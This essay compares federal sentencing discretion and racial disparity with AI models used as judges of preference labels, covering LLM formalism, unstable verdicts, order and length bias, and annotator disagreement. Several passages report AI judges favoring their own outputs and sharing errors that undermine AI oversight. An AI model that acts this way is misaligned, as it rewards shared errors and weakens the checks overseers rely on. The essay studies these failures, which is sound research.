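Applying a rule consistently repeats its errors as well as its insights. Congress overestimated the danger of crack in 1986, and the guidelines then applied that estimate to every crack case. If judges had chosen their own ratios, some might have made worse mistakes, but their disagreement would have shown that something needed attention. An AI judge whose instruction exaggerates the danger of stating a painkiller dose could repeat the error in every relevant comparison. A developer can correct such an error much faster than Congress can change a law, but has to notice it first, and can't detect it from labels that all agree.

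### Who chooses the charge

If the law fixes the sentence for each charge, whoever selects the charge largely determines the sentence. When police find a gun in a drug dealer's car, a federal prosecutor can often choose whether to bring a separate gun charge. If the prosecutor brings it and wins a conviction, the judge must add at least five years, served after any other prison term, even if the extra time seems pointless. Otherwise, the judge can still take the gun into account but does not have to add the five years.

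*Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) repeats a former chief prosecutor's story about an assistant who wanted to drop a gun charge. The assistant said the defendant was a "good ol' boy" from a farm, where everyone had a rifle, and not a gun-toting drug dealer. The defendant was a drug dealer with a gun. Comparing judges' sentences would not reveal this kind of favoritism, because the prosecutor shows it before a judge chooses the sentence.

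Legal scholars call this effect "hydraulic" because discretion removed from one part of the system tends to reappear in another. Starr and Rehavi correct this account by pointing out that prosecutors already had almost unlimited discretion over charges before the guidelines. The guidelines instead gave prosecutors more power, because judges could no longer offset a harsh charge with a lenient sentence. In a 1996 survey, about 75% of federal trial judges and chief probation officers said prosecutors had more influence on the final sentence than anyone else. Guilty pleas rose from 87% of convictions to 97% by 2004, which is consistent with prosecutors having gained bargaining power.

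Similar displacement can happen with preference labels. If an AI judge applies a strict rule to medical questions and a looser standard to everything else, the system that sorts the questions can determine which answer is preferred. A developer could find that the judge is consistent within each category and still miss unequal treatment in the sorting.

### From arrest to sentence

Most studies of racial disparity compare black and white defendants who have the same recommended sentence under the guidelines. Starr and Rehavi instead linked records from four federal agencies to follow cases from arrest to sentencing. They compared black and white male US citizens with similar arrest offenses, criminal histories and other characteristics. Their data used 430 codes for the arrest offense, so they could make finer distinctions than "drugs" or "violence".

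In cases from 2007 to 2009, black men's sentences were on average about 50% longer than white men's before any adjustment. Differences in arrest offense and criminal history explained most of this, but a gap of about 10% remained. The 10% figure excludes drug cases, and Starr and Rehavi put the gap at about 14% with them included.

Prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring a charge with a mandatory minimum against a black man as against a comparable white man. When Starr and Rehavi also accounted for these initial charges, the 10% gap shrank by half. When they used the minimum that applied at sentencing, which the records captured more completely, no unexplained gap remained. Outside drug cases, the gun charge contributed most.

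These results do not prove that prosecutors discriminated, because arrest codes leave out some of what prosecutors know, such as the strength of the evidence. The method could also understate unfairness, because it takes arrests and criminal records as given. If police are more likely to stop and arrest black men for the same conduct, that difference becomes part of the "explained" gap.

Starr and Rehavi then looked for a sudden change when *Booker* gave judges more discretion. They studied five federal appeals circuits where courts had kept applying the mandatory guidelines until the decision. The share of cases in which judges departed from the guidelines rose almost immediately from about 30% to about 40%. If judges had been inclined to use their new discretion against black defendants, part of the effect should have appeared at once.

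After *Booker*, the estimated racial gap in sentence length fell by between 4 and 15 months, depending on the statistical model. But only two of the four estimates were statistically significant, and the same method found apparent breaks in sentence length at four of twelve arbitrary dates. The data give little support to the fear that judges would immediately widen the gap, but they do not establish that judges narrowed it. In cases charged just after *Booker*, the racial gap in mandatory minimums grew by 6 to 11 percentage points, though this seems to have lasted only a few months.

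Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, used data on all federal defendants and found that after *Booker*, black defendants received two more months in prison relative to white defendants, an increase equal to 4% of the average sentence. The gap was larger among judges appointed after the decision, who had never sentenced anyone under mandatory guidelines.

Both results could be right. Starr and Rehavi's method detects immediate changes, while an effect that depends on new judges would take years to appear. Yang also found that prosecutors responded to judges' new discretion by charging black defendants with binding mandatory minimums, so judges may not be responsible for all of the two extra months.

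### A dispute over the yardstick

The Sentencing Commission reported a much larger increase. By its estimate, black men's sentences were 5.5% longer than those of comparable white men shortly before *Booker*, 15.2% longer afterwards and 19.5% longer after *Kimbrough* and *Gall*. It used these figures to argue for tighter limits on judges. Starr and Rehavi dispute the figures, mainly because the Commission treated defendants as comparable if they had the same recommended sentence, which depends partly on prosecutors' decisions.

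Suppose a black man and a white man commit the same crime. Before a reform, prosecutors' choices lead to a recommendation of 60 months for the black man and 50 for the white man, and the judge follows both. The real gap is ten months, but a study that compares sentences with recommendations finds none. After the reform, both recommendations are 50 months, and the judge gives the black man 54 and the white man 50. The real gap has fallen from ten months to four, but the study reports that it has risen from zero to four.

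Something like this seems to have happened. Between 2003 and 2009, the unexplained racial gap in offense levels shrank by nearly one level. When Starr and Rehavi compared people with similar offense levels at sentencing, as most earlier studies had, the racial gap in sentences rose from about 3.2 months to 6.5. When they compared people with similar arrests, the gap fell from 12.7 months to 10.6, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Both calculations used the same sentences, so whether disparity appeared to grow depended on who was compared.

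The argument resumed when the Commission published an update in 2017. One of its main findings was that black men were 21.2% less likely than white men to receive a reduction below the guidelines on a judge's initiative. The Federal Defenders' *Fact Sheet* (2018) replied that the difference was larger when prosecutors supported the reduction. Judges initiated reductions for 26.6% of white men and 22.5% of black men, a difference of 4.1 percentage points. Prosecutors supported them for 31.2% of white men and 24.6% of black men, a difference of 6.6 points.

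The defenders represent people whom mandatory guidelines would often hurt, and their comparison has weaknesses too, since it uses raw rates that do not account for differences between the cases. They also point out that the gap in average sentences has shrunk since *Booker*, but much of the decrease could reflect the new crack law or changes in who was prosecuted. Still, they are right that the Commission cannot settle the question without examining charges and plea deals. The Commission acknowledged that it lacked ready access to data on prosecutors' decisions and that its results did not show that judges discriminated.

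The evidence that charging decisions contribute to the racial gap is stronger than the evidence that judges' discretion does. A return to mandatory guidelines could therefore make judges more consistent while giving more weight to charging decisions, which seem to cause much of the gap. In *Second Looks for Sentencing Equality*, Weiss (2026) argues for giving judges more discretion instead. He thinks laws that let judges reconsider individual sentences can reduce disparities created by prosecutors and legislatures, even though judges will vary in how they use these laws.

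### What the judges' survey can show

Yang cites a 2010 survey in which most federal trial judges preferred advisory guidelines. Such guidelines still give judges a common starting point, so the judges were not asking for unlimited freedom. Most sentences at the time still followed the guidelines, so the preference did not come only from judges who routinely ignored them.

The survey is good evidence that judges often saw cases in which a binding range seemed wrong. But a judge who departs from the guidelines rarely learns how a colleague would have sentenced the same person, so judges can see the harm from unwarranted uniformity much more easily than the harm from disparity.

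A preference for discretion also does not show that judges use it well. A developer who asks annotators whether an instruction is too rigid would face the same problem. The developer would learn more by asking for specific comparisons that the instruction gets wrong, because other people could then check those comparisons to see whether the annotators were right.

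## How AI judges decide, and how repeatably

A federal judge who thinks the guidelines recommend an unjust sentence can now choose a different one. An AI judge could similarly depart from an instruction that favored the wrong answer. To test whether language models do this, legal scholars have given them cases that real judges decided in earlier experiments.

They describe the results in terms of formalism, which means deciding by the stated legal rule alone. Legal realists reply that real judges also respond to fairness, experience and social context. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a strict formalist would have let a murderer inherit from his victim.

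### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international tribunal. They wrote fictitious briefs about one simple legal issue. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with a weak precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic. Each judge saw one of the four versions.

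The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the lower court's decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

Only 31 judges took part, about eight per version. A larger experiment, Spamann (2021), *Judges in the Lab*, gave a similar case to 299 judges in seven countries and barely detected an effect of precedent. The estimated effect was smaller than that of irrelevant facts about the defendant.

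Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the 2016 case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had compared the judges with 91 students from elite US law schools, and GPT-4o behaved like the students.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. According to their summary of the paper, which the AI model Claude drafted and they edited, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They reported "little success" with such prompts in January 2025 and "no success" in their revised abstract.

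### An accident in another state

The second experiment tested rules and standards directly. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The judges had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska, one of which capped the damages an injured person could receive. The accident happened in one state, and both parties lived in the other.

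The researchers told the judges to imagine sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, usually the parties' home state if they share one. The rule and the standard therefore pointed to opposite answers. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

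Posner and Saran gave this problem to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). The model followed the law in 100% of its decisions, under both the rule and the standard. The judges followed it in 52% of theirs. They complied more often under the rule, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also always correct, while some other models made mistakes. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

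With 61 judges, the true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 65%. The judges may have been guessing, but the design allows other explanations. The law required a cap in half of the versions, so a judge who always awarded full damages would comply half the time, as would a judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident.

| What a judge does | Compliance under the rule | Compliance under the standard | Overall |
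|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always awards full damages | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always applies the law of the accident state | 100% | 0% | 50% |

There is some evidence for both habits in the table. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann wrote that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. In a later summary, which Lutzi (2023) published on a conflict-of-laws blog, they added that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the older accident-location rule instead.

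### Errors or equity?

Posner and Saran argue that departing from the law can be a strength, because people can set a rule aside when it would lead to a bad outcome. Norton (2025), a federal bankruptcy judge, quotes their claim that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". They also argue that because GPT-4o decided like the students, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better at judging than professionals.

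That argument is weaker than it looks, because experienced judges may be better than students overall and still be wrong to let a defendant's likeability affect a question of law. They may be better at running a trial or recognizing a dishonest witness, neither of which the experiment tested.

Aristotle wanted judges to correct a law as its maker would have, and it is hard to imagine a lawmaker wanting a war-crimes appeal to depend on whether the defendant seems pleasant. The judges also did not mention the defendant's character, which suggests that they either did not notice its effect or did not think they could defend it.

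The damages case offers better support for equity. A judge who thinks a cap leaves an injured person with too little money has a moral reason to avoid it and can state that reason openly. But a judge who applies the accident-location rule in a state that has abandoned it is probably making a mistake. The 52% figure includes both kinds of departure, so it cannot show how much good the judges' discretion did.

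Sympathy does not seem to affect judges in every kind of case, since Klerman and Spamann found no sympathy effect in the accident case. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, warn that much of judges' behavior remains unexplained and could reflect either law or something else. The experiments give good evidence that judges follow legal instructions less reliably than some models do, but much weaker evidence that judges depart from them for good reasons.

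Posner still wants human judges. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said of a case that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so ..." He gave three main obstacles to replacing human judges with AI. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Courts belong to a complex structure of hierarchies and political pressures that would be hard to reproduce. And models learn from the "official story" in written opinions, which may differ from how judges really decide.

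These objections apply unevenly to preference labels. People's stated reasons can be unreliable too, as the judges in the war-crimes experiment showed. Annotators also usually give labels in private, often without recording a reason, so nobody can challenge their arbitrary choices. The concern that a model learns the official account rather than actual practice applies better. A model that learned about medical advice mostly from published guidance may have seen many official warnings and few conversations in which a pharmacist simply tells someone the dose.

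### Could the models have known the answers?

Both human experiments were public before OpenAI trained the models used in the replications, so the models may have learned from articles about the cases they had to decide. Asking a model whether it has seen an article does not settle this, because models' answers about their training data are unreliable.

GPT-4o probably didn't just copy the published results, because sympathy swayed the judges but not the model. But the published abstract calls the defendant's characteristics "legally irrelevant", which could have taught the model to ignore them. An article about the accident case could similarly have taught GPT-5 which state's law was correct. The best check would be to test the models on new cases with the same structure but different facts, parties and states. A model that can apply the law should do equally well on them.

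Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested other cases. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, and collected about 50,000 decisions on six sets of short fictional cases. The models were again much more rigid than people, so their formalism does not seem to depend on one familiar case.

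### Following one instruction at a time

Katz and Zamir also show that "formalist" is an incomplete description of the models, which were rigid about whichever consideration the instruction named. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. People tended to balance the two under either instruction.

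Asking the models for reasons or showing them precedents changed little. Telling them to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less formalist. This is a little more encouraging than Posner and Saran's result with GPT-4o, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

An AI judge could treat labeling instructions the same way. If a developer tells it never to prefer an answer that states a dose, it would probably reject such an answer even when the user is a pharmacist. If the developer instead tells it to choose whatever helps the user most, it might favor stating the dose to someone who hints at self-harm. The developer could include both aims, but the experiments don't show whether the model would weigh them sensibly or always follow the same one.

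These experiments also differ from value-laden feedback in how answers can be checked. The researchers could treat one answer to the accident case as legally correct and count departures from it, but the instruction "Choose the more helpful answer" comes with no such answer. GPT-5's perfect score shows that a model can accurately apply a difficult legal instruction, including one in the form of a standard, but not that it has good judgment about what is helpful.

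### Asking the same question twice

In these experiments, AI models usually vary less than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who chose sentences in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences differed much less than the judges'. Katz and Zamir also found far less noise among models than among people.

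This comparison overstates how consistent models are relative to judges. The 123 judges have different outlooks, while the repeated answers all come from one model. The judges' sentences would vary even if each judge always gave the same sentence for the same case. In a fairer comparison, each judge would decide the case again after forgetting the first decision. People would probably vary on that test too, as they did when they repeated comparisons of chatbot answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

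Models do not always give the same answer to the same question either. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested leading models on 500 hard questions drawn from real cases. Each question gave the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked which side should win. The models sometimes picked different winners when asked exactly the same question again. This happened even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random.

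That result is compatible with GPT-5's perfect record on the accident case. A small random change in a model's calculations can reverse its verdict when it is almost evenly divided, but not when it strongly favors one side. Models should therefore be least consistent on close questions, which include many of the value-laden ones. A developer who measures consistency on easy comparisons will probably overestimate it.

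### Order, wording and length

An AI judge can give the same verdict every time it sees a prompt, yet give a different one when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter. Suppose a judge compares two answers to a question about painkillers and always picks the one that comes first. It will choose answer A 100 times out of 100 when A comes first, and answer B 100 times out of 100 if the developer swaps them. The judge is perfectly consistent within each order, even though its choice doesn't depend on which answer is better.

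Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of answer order in *Judging the Judges*, using 15 AI judges and more than 150,000 comparisons. They measured separately how often a judge repeated its verdict on an identical prompt and how often it kept its verdict when the answers swapped places. For capable judges, the effect of order went beyond random variation. It depended heavily on the difference in quality between the answers and was strongest when they were close.

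Wills notes that the order of the evidence can influence even human judges assessing criminal cases. But order effects are easier to remedy with an AI judge, because a developer can ask for a verdict in both orders and, if the verdict changes, discard the pair or record a tie. This doubles the cost, which matters little at less than a cent per label.

Changes in wording are harder to deal with because so many are possible. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein reexamined experiments in which scholars asked models to interpret contracts and other legal texts. They found that small changes to the model, its settings or its prompt could change the answer, and often who would win the case. They compare a single prompt to a survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

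This finding is compatible with the evidence that models vary less than people, because models vary little when the prompt is fixed and much more when it changes. A developer usually keeps the prompt fixed while labeling a dataset, so the labels may look very consistent. But if an equally reasonable prompt would have reversed many of them, the labels reflect an accidental choice of words as well as the developer's values. The developer can check for this by writing several versions of the prompt and counting how many labels change.

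The length of an answer can also affect an AI judge's decision. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues asked the same model to answer either concisely or at length, and an AI judge compared its answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to answer at length. After a statistical correction for length, its win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

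Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a bias toward length, because the longer answer is still longer in second place. A developer also cannot fix the bias by cutting every answer to the same length, because a longer answer is sometimes better. If a judge picks the longer of two answers about a painkiller, and that answer states the dose, the judge may be responding to the information or only to the length. If it is responding only to the length, the trained model will learn to pad its replies on every subject.

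Irrelevant facts about people can also affect verdicts. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested 16 models on legal cases while changing details such as a defendant's personal characteristics, and found widespread inconsistency and bias. The more inconsistent models tended to be less biased. This could be partly a statistical effect, because bias is harder to detect when answers vary a lot. Still, a developer who picks the most consistent judge could end up with one of the more biased ones.

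AI models do not necessarily share people's biases, so checking an AI judge only for familiar human biases can miss others. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models were more consistent than human jurors and gave guilty verdicts in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for people. Both groups were biased against white defendants. But the models rated guilt as more likely when someone had reported the alleged crime quickly, while reporting speed hardly affected people's judgments.

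### Preferring familiar answers

AI judges often compare answers from several models, including their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models scored their own text higher than other text that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own writing more accurately, the preference became stronger.

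Hiding which model wrote an answer does not stop a judge from favoring its own answers, because it can recognize its own style or find it more natural. Using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem either. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges also favored models whose mistakes resembled their own. If the judge and the model being trained learned from similar data, the judge could therefore reward the model for keeping the errors they share.

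### Why a panel of AI judges can fail

Taking a majority vote among several AI judges works well if their mistakes are unrelated, but often they aren't. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

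Suppose nine AI judges are each wrong on 10% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about one pair in 1,100. But if 6% of pairs mislead all nine judges, and each judge makes its other mistakes independently, the majority is wrong on 6% of pairs, even though each judge is still wrong on 10%. Adding more judges would not help, just as adding more annotators did not help with pairs that misled them all.

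| | All errors unrelated | 6% of pairs mislead every judge |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of nine is wrong | 0.1% | 6% |
| The nine are wrong when they all agree | Almost never | 9% |

In the second case, disagreement among the judges is a poor warning sign of a wrong label. When the judges disagree, the majority is nearly always right, because the disagreement comes from isolated mistakes. When all nine agree, they are wrong 9% of the time. A developer who asks people to review only the pairs on which the AI judges disagree would therefore mostly check correct labels and miss nearly all of the wrong ones.

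Real errors do not divide this neatly, but high agreement between models is a reason to suspect that they share some errors. In *TaP*, different models agreed more than 90% of the time. If two equally accurate judges make unrelated errors, they must each be right about 95% of the time to agree that often. That accuracy is plausible for easy comparisons, but for close, value-laden ones that divide informed people, it seems more likely that the models agree because they have learned similar preferences.

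To find errors that the AI judges share, a developer needs judgments from a source that does not make the same mistakes. People could label a random sample of the pairs on which all the AI judges agree. In the example, 200 such pairs would contain about 17 wrong labels, enough to reveal a pattern if most of them concerned, say, people taking other medicines. For the painkiller question itself, the sample could show that people were divided where the AI judges were unanimous, but not that the AI judges were wrong.

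## Discretion and disagreement in preference labels

Annotators may disagree over a pair of answers because some of them misapplied the developer's principles, or because different principles favor different answers and somebody has to choose between them. Buyl and colleagues propose to tell these situations apart by checking each pair against a list of principles, one at a time, and comparing the result with an annotator's label.

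### Consensus, conflict and indifference

A principle can favor the first answer, the second, or neither. The principles are in consensus if at least one favors an answer and none favors the other. They conflict if some favor one answer and some favor the other, and they are indifferent if none favors either. Three principles are enough to produce all of these results for the painkiller question.

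| Pair of answers | "Be helpful" favors | "Avoid harm" favors | "Refer to experts" favors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose with a warning, or "ask a doctor" | The dose | Neither | "Ask a doctor" | Conflict |
| Dose with a warning, or dose without one | Neither | The warning | Neither | Consensus |
| The same dose and warning in different words | Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference |

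An annotator who prefers the answer that gives the dose without a warning violates these principles. One who prefers "ask a doctor" puts referral ahead of helpfulness, which the principles allow. Annotators may also choose either of two wordings of the same answer, but none of the listed principles can explain that choice.

Buyl and colleagues define arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs on which an annotator picks the answer that the principles count against. An annotator who does this on three of ten such pairs has an arbitrariness of 30%.

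When two principles favor different answers, an annotator's choice shows which one they put first. The researchers count how often the annotator sides with each principle in these conflicts. They then give every principle a weight, called its priority, using the formula that links reward scores to labels. If an annotator sides with "be helpful" in 60% of conflicts between "be helpful" and "refer to experts", helpfulness gets a weight about 0.41 higher.

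Discrepancy is the share of all pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed rankings 100% and unrelated rankings about 50%. Because discrepancy depends only on order, it can miss large differences. For example, if human annotators favor helpfulness over another principle in 60% of conflicts and an AI judge does so in 99%, both rank helpfulness higher, so that pair adds nothing to their discrepancy.

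### Two safety datasets

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH preference data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that sought public input on an AI model's principles. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair followed each principle better.

The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest they were in consensus or indifferent.

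| Source of labels | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy with people, HH | Discrepancy with people, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | n/a | n/a |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model (Mistral-7B) | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
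| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o's arbitrariness score is nearly circular because GPT-4o supplied the judgments that defined the consensus. The score mostly shows that the model's overall verdicts match its own reading of the principles, as the researchers acknowledge.

"Arbitrariness" is also a harsh word for the human annotators' choices. Anthropic had largely let them decide what "harmful" meant, so they were not disobeying the 21 principles. A consensus can rest on a single principle if the other 20 favor neither response, and any mistake GPT-4o made in applying that principle counts against the annotator. Even so, the HH labels matched the consensus 71% of the time, which is about as often as two people agree in many preference datasets.

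Some of the labels were still poor. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reexamined part of Anthropic's data and found clear mistakes. In one conversation, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked what else the chatbot would recommend. The annotator preferred an answer that discussed only board games to one that suggested other activities. In other pairs, both answers were harmful or wrong, and because annotators could not reject both, they had to pick one more or less at random.

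The fine-tuned reward models deviated from the consensus less often than the people whose labels they were trained on, much as Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists whose judgments they imitated.

The discrepancy scores are less circular, because when principles conflict there is no agreed answer for GPT-4o to match. GPT-4o's discrepancy score of 35.1% on HH means it ordered about 74 of the 210 pairs of principles differently from the annotators. The annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek mostly put supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top. A developer who replaced the annotators with GPT-4o would therefore have changed which principles tended to take priority, even without rewriting any of them.

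Asking annotators a different question can change their ranking of principles about as much as replacing them with GPT-4o. The PKU annotators judged which answer was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking from their helpfulness judgments had a discrepancy of 25.6% with the ranking from their overall judgments. GPT-4o's discrepancy with the same overall ranking was 25.1%.

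Newer models reach verdicts similar to people's but still give different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of human annotators on 88–89% of ethical judgments. But when people and models named the commonsense moral principles behind their judgments, the average overlap between people and models was 0.35, where 1 means identical lists. The overlap was 0.42 between people and 0.69 between leading models. People's reasons differed from each other almost as much as from the models', so the models are distinctive mainly because their reasons are so similar to each other.

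### Three roles for annotators

When principles conflict, someone has to use discretion, but the conflict doesn't determine who should. Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators can have, which imply different ways of treating disagreement.

In the first role, extension, annotators answer as they think the developer would. A label that differs from the developer's view counts as a mistake, and the developer can overrule it. Coyne puts InstructGPT's annotators in this role. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it tended to reject applicants who agreed with those researchers less than 75% of the time.

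In the second role, annotators provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. If pharmacists disagree about whether the painkiller dose is correct, at least one of them is wrong, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to find the answer. But a majority vote on whether "ask a doctor" is patronizing would discard the split in opinion, which is what the developer wants to measure.

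In the third role, annotators have authority. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random and representative group whose choice binds the developer because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. The developer should not remove dissenters from such a group, but the group still has to reach decisions, so the final label does not always have to preserve the disagreement. A majority vote may be fair, especially if people who lose on one question can win on others. A small group that loses every time has a stronger case for extra weight.

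| Role | What a 60–40 split over the dose means | What to do with the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's view | Up to 40% misread the developer's policy, or the policy is unclear | Remove it, and clarify the policy |
| Evidence about a fact | Some annotators are wrong | Remove it, by majority vote or by using better-informed annotators |
| Evidence about a community's views | About 40% of the community disagrees | Keep the percentages |
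| Authority as representatives | The group is divided | Keep it while collecting labels, then apply a fair decision procedure |

An obvious objection to the authority role is that the developer hires the annotators, writes the questions and decides how to count the answers. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then let them decide. That comparison holds only if the developer accepts decisions it dislikes. If a company quietly filters out annotators who disagree with its staff, then tells the public that its annotators decided, it shifts responsibility without giving up control.

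Unclear instructions can produce disagreement even among people who share the same values. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a contractor could judge this by company policy, their own opinion or community standards. Two contractors who both personally favor stating the dose could give opposite labels because one of them guesses that OpenAI would rather leave it out.

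Coyne recommends splitting feedback into parts and choosing a role for each. In the painkiller example, people with medical knowledge could check the dose, and the developer could settle the tone. Reasonable people keep disagreeing about whether adults should get such information without first seeing a doctor, so Coyne's approach would leave that question either to the developer's policy or to representatives of the public.

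An AI judge can extend a developer's view and provide evidence about facts or opinions, but it cannot have authority in Coyne's sense because it isn't a member of the public. At most, it can apply principles that a representative group has chosen.

### Why annotators disagree

The best role also depends on what people disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets of general chatbot conversations in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where every preference was slight.

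The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, noted in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting was noted in 20% and 32%, unclear requests in 20% and 22%, and factual or other errors in 14% and 24%. In one unclear request, a user told a chatbot to "pretend you are a postgresql server", and one answer described such a server while the other imitated its command line.

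Most of this disagreement is not about moral values, and a developer could reasonably settle much of it with a house style. Refusals are closer to the painkiller case. In MultiPref, annotators chose between two ways of refusing in 20% of the sampled pairs, and between refusing and complying in 5%. These causes are informed guesses, because the researchers did not ask the annotators for their reasons, and the researchers themselves agreed only moderately about the causes.

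Yeh and colleagues found a different mix in Anthropic's data, which focuses more on harm. In pairs with low agreement, 37% of the problems came from different thresholds, where annotators saw the same flaw but disagreed about how serious it was. Another 29% came from different criteria, and 28% from subjective questions that lacked context. Better instructions could fix some of the threshold problems, but the missing context, which also divides people over the painkiller, is harder to supply.

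Expertise does not necessarily make raters agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers about mental health using a shared eight-factor rubric. The reliability of their ratings, roughly the share of variation that comes from the answers and not from the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

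In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches that prioritized safety, keeping the user engaged, or cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the ratings erases these philosophies. Some of the disagreement, however, came from how strictly each psychiatrist rated. Their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and comparing answers in pairs would remove such differences. Three people are too few to show how common each approach is, but the interviews show that a low reliability score can come from careful experts who know why they disagree.

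Researchers have also looked for differences between social groups. PRISM contains preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and DICES contains many safety ratings for each of its chatbot conversations. Jafari and colleagues report that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement in DICES. Yet *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), which used safety data with 123 ratings per item, found only a weak demographic signal. Both findings can be true, because a large sample can reveal a real difference between groups that is still too small to predict an individual's judgment.

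Differences between groups of raters can matter even if they are small on average. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images. South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24–28 items as biased that other raters had marked safe. A majority vote in a pool with few such raters would have recorded those items as safe.

Filling quotas for each demographic group would still miss much of the variation. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's moral values and rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do. Its own analysis finds that culture matters in PRISM and DIVE, although neither dataset was designed to provoke cultural disagreement. Developers who want to preserve differences in values may therefore need to ask annotators about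 their values directly.

### What a single label leaves out

Suppose 60 of 100 people choose the painkiller answer that states the dose, and on another question 95 of 100 prefer one of the two answers. A majority vote reduces each result to a single label for the preferred answer. A reward model that best fit all 200 individual labels would score the preferred answer 0.41 higher than the alternative on the first question and 2.94 higher on the second. The two majority labels omit the vote split, so they provide no basis for treating the questions differently.

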